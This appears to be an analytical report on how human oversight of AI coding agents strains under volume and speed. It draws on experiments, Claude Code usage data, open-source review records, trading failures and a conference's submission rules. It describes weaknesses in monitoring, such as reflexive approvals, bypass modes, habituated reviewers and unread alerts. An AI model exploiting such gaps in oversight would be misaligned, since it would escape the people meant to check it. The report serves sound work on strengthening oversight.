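Sometimes a reviewer can't judge an action from the approval prompt alone. An agent might ask to send a file to an approved auditor, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the file contains raw invoices and the user allowed only totals. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed each of 80 volunteers one of four displays and asked them to make 12 decisions each, half of them on harmful requests.

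| What the display showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

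Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last gain, from the log to the organized display, might be due to chance. The organized display didn't help when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps.

Better reviews also took twice as long. At the median times, a reviewer could answer about 220 short prompts an hour but only 108 organized ones. Suppose 220 requests arrive in an hour and 22 are harmful. With short prompts, she would review them all and stop about ten of the harmful ones. With the organized display, she would review half and stop about eight. If the other half then went ahead without review, more harmful requests would be carried out than with short prompts. The organized display is an improvement only if the institution holds the remaining requests, reduces their number or adds a reviewer.

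In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new display helped 12 people find an agent's errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier part of the research, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

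### Planted test cases

Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors to measure how many of them reviewers catch. Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 test trials with feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms.

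Most other remedies for missed rare targets have failed, including making people wait before they answer and filming them. Becker and colleagues conclude that test cases work by making targets seem more common, and that they help only with targets that resemble the planted ones. A reviewer who often sees planted deletion commands may get better at catching deletions but still miss a stolen password.

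Other results are less favorable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research in which only one of seven manipulations helped. That manipulation, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

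Test cases also take up reviewers' time. Adding 50 test cases to every 250 real ones increases the work by 20%, which would raise a team's utilization from 80% to 96%. In the earlier queueing example with ten reviewers, the average wait would grow from about one minute to 11.

Reviewers' scores also depend on how hard the planted errors are to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, while wrongly objecting to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so an institution that plants only blatant errors will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch in general.

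Real failures may also sharpen attention, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Some mistakes caused a visible test failure, and others silently passed the tests. The programmers fixed only 28 of 71 silent mistakes. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

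Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after adjusting for that. If the difference holds up, planted cases would have to be frequent, which makes the reviewing time they take harder to avoid.

### Rest, rotation and several agents at once

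If the problem is fatigue, rest is the natural remedy, but none of these experiments with agents tested it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue and deliberately slowing them down at important points. Their position paper draws on older research and doesn't test these proposals. Rest may not help if reviewers approve dangerous commands because they have learned to expect safe ones.

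*ParallelPilot* tested a dashboard that helps developers plan and monitor the work of several coding agents running in parallel. With it, 16 developers completed tickets at a 63% higher rate, supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest moment, and spent less effort keeping track of the agents. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. The dashboard increased the amount of work that needs checking, and there was no evidence that it improved the checking.

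### Individuals and institutions

These experiments test how well one person catches a bad action, not how well an institution does. A company may also have automated tests, a second reviewer and an auditor who reads the logs later, so its overall protection could be much better than 13.6%.

Adding reviewers could also help less than their number suggests. If two people each missed 86.4% of dangerous commands independently, together they would still miss about 75%. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if they see the same prompts and have the same deadlines, and each may relax because of the other. Becker and colleagues report that studies have produced conflicting results on whether a second reader reduces the rare-target effect at all.

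The experiments also don't vary things managers control, such as whether reviewers get into trouble for delays or can refuse work when they have too much. Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts that these incentives affect how carefully people check. To test that, a company could randomly assign whole departments different workloads and rules, plant the same errors in each, and count how many take effect.

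## Usage records and field studies of coding agents

In an experiment, researchers know which actions are harmful because they planted them, but the participants usually have little to lose. Usage records show what people do with their own projects, but seldom show which of an agent's actions were mistakes. Most of these records come from software development, which accounted for nearly half of the about one million agent actions that Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled from the service companies use to build Claude into their products. Programmers' tools also log approvals, and open-source projects publicly record who reviewed which change.

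### Approving commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks many users approve by reflex. They may, but the approval rate can't show this, because the rate depends on how many commands should be approved.

An approval rate doesn't measure how well a reviewer catches harmful commands. Suppose an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, ten of which are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%. One reviewer rejects the ten harmful commands and 20 harmless ones that she would rather the agent did differently. Another rejects 30 at random and most likely stops none of the harmful ones. Both approve 97%. Researchers can tell the two apart only if they know which commands were harmful, as Anthropic did in its experiment with 1,053 testers.

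The 97% also leaves out everyone who has stopped answering prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets Claude Code run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic found that 5% of these rules allow any command. Another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. About 62% of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" on a command or used bypass mode, which switches the prompts off, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic had earlier described skipping all permissions as unsafe in most situations.

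Some automatic approval is reasonable. Galbraith recommended rules for routine decisions, and developers gain little from approving every run of a project's tests. Bypass mode may also be fine in an isolated environment that contains nothing valuable, and the figures don't separate those sessions from the rest. But a rule that allows every Python program covers exceptional actions as well as routine ones, so the user is never asked about the exceptions. A company that relies on employees to approve each command should check their settings, because many employees may no longer be asked for approval.

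### Approving plans

Claude Code can also write a plan and ask the user to approve it before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely. That is plausible, because the user reads a plan in ordinary language while she is still thinking about what she wants, whereas she sees a command in the middle of the job and may have to work out what it is for.

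The two rates aren't directly comparable because one plan covers many commands. If a user has a 3% chance of rejecting each command, independently of the others, she will reject at least one command in 39% of tasks that need 16 commands. She may also reject a plan only because she prefers another approach, and people who ask for a plan probably expect to discuss it.

People reject many of the changes that coding agents submit to open-source projects. Each change is submitted as a pull request, which the people who run the project can examine before merging it into the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 11,048 closed pull requests from agents in popular projects and found that 4,274 of them, or 39%, were rejected. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected pull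 requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Sometimes another change had already solved the problem.

These figures give some support to reviewing fewer, larger decisions. A company could have people approve the plan and the finished change, and leave the commands in between to rules or an automated reviewer. But approval covers only what is in the plan. An agent with an approved plan to "remove duplicate records" might run a command that empties the whole table. The company would still need a separate check before any command that nobody can undo.

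### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

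In Anthropic's interpretation, people are changing how they oversee coding agents, from approving every step to watching for trouble. It argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. Results from its own employees are encouraging. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

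But interruptions rise partly because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by rejecting a command, so they have to interrupt it. None of the five common reasons Anthropic lists for interrupting is specifically about preventing harm. In 32% of cases, users wanted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

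The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more independence from their first week. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may just come from people discovering the settings.

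Interrupting works only if the user notices a problem before the action takes effect, so a user can't interrupt a deletion that takes a second. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so someone who looks away for a minute will often come back to finished work. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people can watch a screen attentively for that long, though they can still redirect a long job that is going in the wrong direction.

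How much this matters depends on how many actions are irreversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible in its sample of actions from other companies' products, or about 8,000 in every million. People were less involved in harder work, taking part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

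Agents can make up for some gaps in human oversight by stopping themselves. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to seek approval or confirmation. These counts don't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

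The shift from approving actions to interrupting them therefore looks sensible for steering the work, where a late correction wastes some time. But it weakens oversight of irreversible actions, unless a safeguard that doesn't depend on the user's attention stops them.

### What developers say they do

Logs don't show whether people are watching while an agent runs. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for an hour each about what they did before, during and after an agent's work. All used agents at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, sometimes monitored it while it ran, and reviewed the results.

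The developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely monitored agents in real time and did most of their checking afterward. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. This is some evidence against the idea that experienced users switch from approving agents' actions to watching them work. However, these developers gave their agents small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues think made monitoring less necessary.

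Developers found it hard to check agents' code because they hadn't written it and there was so much of it. Corrections made checking harder. When a developer asks an agent to fix one part of a change, it may alter other parts too, so she has to read everything again. If a change needs three rounds of correction, she has to review it four times. Counting the changes that agents submit will therefore understate how much review is needed.

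The developers had found four ways to save time:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or a summary of the changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

Reading an agent's plan is enough if the agent follows it, and tests are a good substitute for reading the code if they cover what the software is supposed to do. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. But several developers had their agents write tests as well as code, and an agent that misunderstands the task can make the same mistake in both.

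Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is harder to defend, because it reduces scrutiny where the reviewer is least likely to happen to notice an error. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that it looked fine. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed. Language models often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

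Some developers avoided these shortcuts. One said of serious software that other teams depend on, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others let agents do almost anything on a prototype. Reviewing more where mistakes matter more roughly matches Tushman and Nadler's principle of fit.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents handled shorter tasks than they do now. Interviews like these are a good way to find out which shortcuts people take, but they don't measure how common each shortcut is or how many errors it lets through.

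### Review in open-source projects

Public records of pull requests provide better numbers. AIDev, a dataset that several research groups have used, contains more than 932,000 pull requests from 2025. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an estimate by Robbes and colleagues that 22–29% of more than 120,000 projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with agent activity on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

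Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests from agents and found that 61% had no recorded review of any kind. They then compared pull requests from agents and people in projects that had both. The percentages in the table are calculated from their counts.

| | Agents, all projects | Agents, projects with both | People, projects with both |
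|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI reviewers only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least one human reviewer | 16% | 30% | 31% |

The 61% therefore mostly reflects the projects involved. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part in almost the same share of each, but they did less reviewing of the agents' work. About a quarter of their comments on it were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2% of their comments on people's work. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated tools, reviewers wrote an average of 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human pull request, including remarks like "thanks".

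A missing record of review doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the code. A developer who runs an agent on her own computer may read every line before she submits the change, without leaving any record of this in the project's history.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developer who had invoked the agent was the only one to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests in its sample. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Independent review is more common for agents' work than for people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less common if she counts as the author. A person who asked for a change and wants it finished is a weaker check than a colleague. An institution should decide in its own rules how to count that person before it reports a review rate.

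Human review also became more common. The share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 toward the rate for human-written pull requests, about 14%, in early 2026. In these projects, oversight at first lagged behind adoption and then largely caught up, at least as measured by recorded reviews.

The time series doesn't show how careful the reviews were. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As these reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller over this period, and the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects didn't rise.

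A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), tested whether approvals rose because agents improved over those months. After adjusting for the date, it found that experience was still associated with more approvals for 65% of reviewers, while the date itself made almost no difference. This counts against improving agents as the main cause, but reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer tasks. Nobody planted errors in these projects to test the reviewers, so the higher approval rate could reflect either better work or less careful review.

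Agarwal and colleagues note that their trend runs opposite to reports of reviewers becoming laxer. Both can be true, because the trend concerns how many changes get reviewed, while the reports concern how demanding each reviewer is. A project could go from reviewing half of its agents' changes to nearly all of them while its reviewers became easier to satisfy.

The evidence on waiting times is also mixed. Agarwal and colleagues report that agents' pull requests are merged several times faster than people's, but *Habituation at the Gate* reports that the time before a review rose about 3.5-fold as reviewers gained experience. The difference may be partly because developers who merge their own agents' work don't have to wait for a busy colleague. The longer waits, together with fewer comments, match Bartolucci and Vivo's model of a congested queue, in which reviewers read less. But the records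 don't separate the time a change spends waiting from the time someone spends reading it, so they can't confirm that reviewers read less.

### Defects after merging

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that fixed a specific problem in an earlier one. They used a language model to judge each candidate and checked samples of its judgments by hand. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with an uncertainty range of 1.10 to 2.39.

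The difference per change is modest, but volume magnifies it. At these rates, a team that merges 1,000 human-written changes a month will later have to fix about 23 of them. If agents raise its output to 5,000 changes, it will have to fix about 184, eight times as many. Agents may do much of that work, since 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the agent that made the original change. But somebody still has to notice each problem, and each fix adds to the review queue.

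Risky changes were difficult to select for closer review because the signals that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could observe at the time of merging were nearly the same for changes that later needed a fix and changes that didn't. The number of commits, the separate steps in which an agent built up its change, was more useful. Within a project, changes with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of later needing a fix.

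The comparison covers changes merged in the first half of 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then. It also counts only the problems that somebody found and fixed. The true difference could be larger if people examine agents' code less closely after merging as well as before, or smaller if agents make small repairs so easy that developers make more of them.

### Managing agents at Anthropic

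*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) covers a company where agents do much more of the work. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that engineers' commits had increased fivefold in six months.

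*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) estimates how long employees would take to read one week of agent output at 250 words a minute. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, and finance staff 43. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, more than the 168 in a week. Much of that output is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, so the 424 hours doesn't measure how much review is needed. But engineers can't read all of it, so they depend on something else, such as a summary, a test or another agent, to decide what to look at.

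Employees responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, which includes monitoring agents' work and building tools to see what agents are doing. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, and Hochstein reports that its share was highest in infrastructure, at 29%. Some employees had an agent sort requests from other agents, or had one agent review another's output. In Galbraith's terms, they were building vertical information systems.

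The 22% is a share of sessions, not working hours, and includes preparing instructions for agents as well as checking their work. It shows that supervising agents is a growing part of the activity, but it doesn't measure whether that supervision catches mistakes.

Agents also spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez presents this as a bottleneck, which it is for output, but it is partly reassuring for oversight because a waiting agent isn't continuing without its supervisor. Hochstein notes that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The danger is that managers will see idle agents as waste and remove the points at which they wait. One employee described "eternal pressure" to work as fast as possible and use Claude for everything.

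The agents were also bad at showing which requests were urgent. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as if they had cut a finger. A supervisor with ten such agents has to open every request to find out which are urgent, so better labels might save her more time than reading faster.

The median employee's meeting time also rose by 20% in a year. Some of that reflects the company's growth, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. This fits Galbraith's prediction that people turn to lateral relations when the hierarchy can't settle everything, though the increase could have many causes.

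Meanwhile, junior employees fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires. Catalini and colleagues had warned that automating junior jobs would leave fewer people with the experience to check agents' work. Anthropic can hire experienced engineers from elsewhere, but that doesn't help the industry as a whole.

Anthropic is unusual because it makes the agents and its staff have every reason to use them heavily. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of users in a software vendor's usage data run only one or two agents at a time. Most companies therefore still have time to decide which actions need a person's approval before their employees face hundreds of hours of unread output.

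## Cases of institutions overtaken by speed or volume

Stock exchanges and brokers had to supervise fast software long before companies had AI agents. Trading programs mostly follow fixed rules, so they are a poor guide to how an agent might misbehave, but their failures help show what people can do about a mistake that spreads in seconds. Regulators have reconstructed several of these failures minute by minute.

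### Knight Capital's unread emails

On August 1, 2012, a 45-minute software error cost Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, explains the error in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a case Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

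Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. The code reused a setting that had once activated an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. On August 1, customer orders that used the setting activated the old function on that server. The function should have stopped trading once it had filled each customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disconnected it from the counter that triggered the stop. It turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, at about 1,500 trades a second.

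An internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the error between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. One person can easily read an email a minute, so Knight had enough staff to catch the error, but it had never made this anyone's job.

Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account almost immediately after the market opened, but by then noticing the problem was not enough. The account had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion. If they had built up at an even pace, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

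Staff then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which switched on the old function there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Losses averaged $10 million a minute, so a ten-minute diagnosis cost about $100 million.

Knight's problem was therefore speed, and the remedy was an automated check that acts before an order is sent. The SEC had already required such checks in its market access rule, adopted in November 2010, which obliges brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight's staff reviewed the company's controls and concluded that they complied. But the staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order router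 itself malfunctioned.

Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. After the 2012 loss, the SEC brought what it called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

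### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The bank's order form accepted either a sum of money or a number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the field for units. This created an order worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the bank's two British regulators.

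The trader checked the value, but a price feed was down, so the program had multiplied the number of units by −1 instead of by the index price of about $7,684. The field showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected to see.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible, and reading all of them would have taken 40 screens. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all at once. Another box showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

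One of the soft warnings concerned the order's total size but omitted the figure because price data was missing. A warning that the order was worth $444 billion would probably have been more useful than the other 710 warnings.

Software stopped most of the order anyway, as the FCA's figures show.

| What happened to the order | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
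| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected part, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended part after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest could still trade until the trader canceled it | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Citigroup actually sold | 283, in part | $1.4 billion |

The trader had also chosen an algorithm that spread the sale over the rest of the day. This was slack in Galbraith's sense, although nobody intended it as a safeguard. In the 14 minutes before the trader canceled the order, Citigroup sold less than 1% of the $189 billion that had reached the algorithm. Even those sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a broad index of European shares within five minutes.

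The people responsible for monitoring did much worse than the software. The desk that normally watched these orders was short-staffed because of planned leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order. The covering desk received 284 alerts within six seconds and escalated none of them. Its staff were busy calling colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. A separate team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had canceled the order.

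The trader found the mistake by looking at one number. The bank's risk system should have shown that the bank stood to gain from rising prices on about $1.1 billion of shares. Instead, it showed that the bank stood to gain from falling prices on $800 million of shares, and that amount was growing.

Both volume and speed overtook Citigroup's oversight. There were more alerts than anyone would read, and the order began trading within a minute. The bank lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. Within two weeks it had added a hard block that cancels any group of orders worth more than $4 billion. The block causes traders almost no inconvenience, because its threshold is about 70 times the size of the order the trader meant to place. But it would let a $3 billion mistake through, so the bank also lowered its limit for a single stock from $2 billion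 to $250 million.

Another correction will create more work. One control suspends trading in a stock if the price moves too far after an order arrives. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and then never reviewed it. Citigroup has now returned the threshold to 5%. On volatile days, the control will suspend more legitimate orders, and somebody will have to release them.

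The Prudential Regulation Authority also describes a smaller loss at the bank, of $2.7 million, in 2018. The monitoring system showed alerts in the order they came in, without ranking them by size or urgency, and staff noticed a rejected sell order only after the market had closed. Anthropic's engineers have the same complaint about agents that make every request look equally urgent.

### The five-second pause

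The crash of May 6, 2010, spread beyond one firm. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points and then quickly recovered, ending the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, released their staff's findings that September.

They traced the start of the crash to one large seller of E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The seller wanted to sell 75,000 contracts and used an algorithm to do it. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm placed orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It therefore sold faster when trading was heavy, including when other programs raised the volume by buying the contracts and immediately reselling them.

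It sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange CME paused trading in the contract for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. Afterward the selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared and the price began to recover.

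If the five-second pause helped, it gave buyers and their programs a moment to place orders before the next sale pushed the price down further. It was too short for anyone to investigate the crash, and it didn't stop the original seller, whose algorithm kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose.

### Whether halts help

The timing does not show that the pause in E-mini trading caused the recovery. CME Group, which runs the exchange, puts the day's lowest price at 2:45:28, the same second the pause began. A safeguard that triggers only after an extreme fall will often come just before a rebound, whether or not it causes one. There was no second E-mini market without a pause for comparison, and CME Group had an interest in the success of its own safeguard.

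The futures pause also didn't cover individual stocks, where FOW dates a second shortage of buyers to 2:45. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trade in volatile stocks, but other exchanges didn't use it. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' early hypothesis that slowing trade on only one exchange made matters worse. Sellers who met a delay in New York could go to other exchanges, which might have even fewer buyers.

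After the flash crash of May 2010, regulators and the industry pushed for common rules across markets. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt across all US markets for any stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). CME Group (2010) called for uniform price limits and for other exchanges to adopt brief pauses like its own. The United States later replaced the single-stock halts with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a stock's recent average price and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

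In Galbraith's terms, a halt is slack, while price bands and pre-trade limits are automated checks. A broker's pre-trade limit mostly inconveniences that broker's own traders, whereas a market-wide halt also prevents trading by investors who had nothing to do with the mistake and may urgently need to sell.

Trading halts can even encourage the panic they are meant to stop. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused its stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and the authorities suspended it. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them. Investors were already nervous, so the market might have fallen a long way without the rule, but a threshold that everybody can see approaching is clearly risky.

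The case for halts is therefore stronger for containing an obvious malfunction than for calming a frightened market. Knight's router should have stopped, and no investor would have been worse off. The New York exchange's experience also gives a company with AI agents a reason to check what a stop button covers. Pausing an agent in the payment system achieves little if the agent can still send the same request by email or through another agent.

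### The failures that didn't happen

Regulators wrote about Knight and Citigroup because something went wrong there, and they write less often about institutions that cope. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013. If a trader there ever typed 58 million into the wrong field, the block would have canceled the order, and no regulator would have had reason to investigate.

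Cases chosen this way can't show how often oversight fails or how much a particular weakness raises the risk. Knight ignored automated emails before it lost $460 million, but presumably many companies ignore such emails and never suffer a comparable loss. To find out whether ignored warnings predict disasters, researchers would also have to count them at companies that had no disaster.

Hindsight also makes remedies look more reliable than they are. The SEC says that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted Knight's loss, but a second technician who had checked hundreds of correct installations might also have missed the eighth server. The case for an automatic limit is stronger because such a limit doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

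### STOC's doubled submissions

STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, announced its response to overload before knowing whether it would work, so this case is less prone to hindsight bias. Its committee has to choose the best submissions, and AI has made papers much easier to produce. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that people can now make progress on important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them.

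STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its organizers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The public list of submissions has 1,665. By the organizers' count, submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50% and 66% in a year, and those to ICLR, a machine learning conference, tripled to 60,000.

STOC's committee has 99 members. If three of them read each paper, every member has about 50 papers to read, compared with 24 when there were 800 submissions. The deadline for papers was November 2, and STOC has promised decisions by February 1, so each member would have to read almost four papers a week, including over the holidays. Outside reviewers help, but they are busy with other conferences, which are also growing.

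A fixed date rules out the usual symptom of overload. The committee can't let a backlog grow for a year, so if it has too much work it must either reject papers faster or read them less carefully. STOC chose several measures to avoid that:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors must give their names and post their papers publicly.
- At least one author must explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
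- Reviewers may use language models to help them, but remain responsible for their judgments.

The limit of five papers per author is the most direct control on volume, and resembles the rate limits that companies put on agents. But it doesn't cap the total. A thousand newcomers with one paper each could more than double the committee's work without anyone reaching the limit. The limit may also change whose names appear on papers, because three colleagues who sign everything together can submit only five, but can submit 15 if they divide the papers among themselves.

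ICLR went further by limiting authors who have never published at a major AI conference to one paper each, while everyone else may submit 20. This deals with the thousand newcomers better than STOC's rule does, but it treats an unknown researcher with two good papers worse than a well-known one with 20 mediocre ones.

The video makes submitting more work, because someone who can generate ten papers over a weekend still has to learn enough about each to talk about it for 20 minutes, on camera and in person. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, expects this to add some friction and to check that at least one author understands the paper. It also adds work for honest authors. The 1,665 papers would come with roughly 700 hours of video, not counting preparation.

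Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which limits their extra work. But STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper with a poor talk without considering its technical merits. An overloaded reviewer can therefore reject a paper after ten minutes instead of spending days on the proof, and a correct and important result could fail because its author is a bad speaker. *Computational Complexity* raises concerns about unconscious bias and about authors who aren't native speakers of English, and expresses hope that reviewers will concentrate on the paper.

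Naming the authors makes people answer for what they submit and makes it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. But STOC had begun removing authors' names only in 2023, and reviewers can now be swayed by famous names again. Public posting lets reviewers use AI tools without breaching confidentiality, though it may lead some authors to hold back early results they would once have submitted and improved later. The limit of five may hurt students whose adviser works with many people.

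STOC also requires its committee to read only the first 12 pages of each paper, although authors must provide full proofs. An error on page 40 may therefore go unnoticed unless a reviewer or an AI tool looks for it. The year before, STOC offered to have an AI tool check authors' papers before submission and didn't show the committee the results. Such checks could remove some mistakes before reviewers spend time on them.

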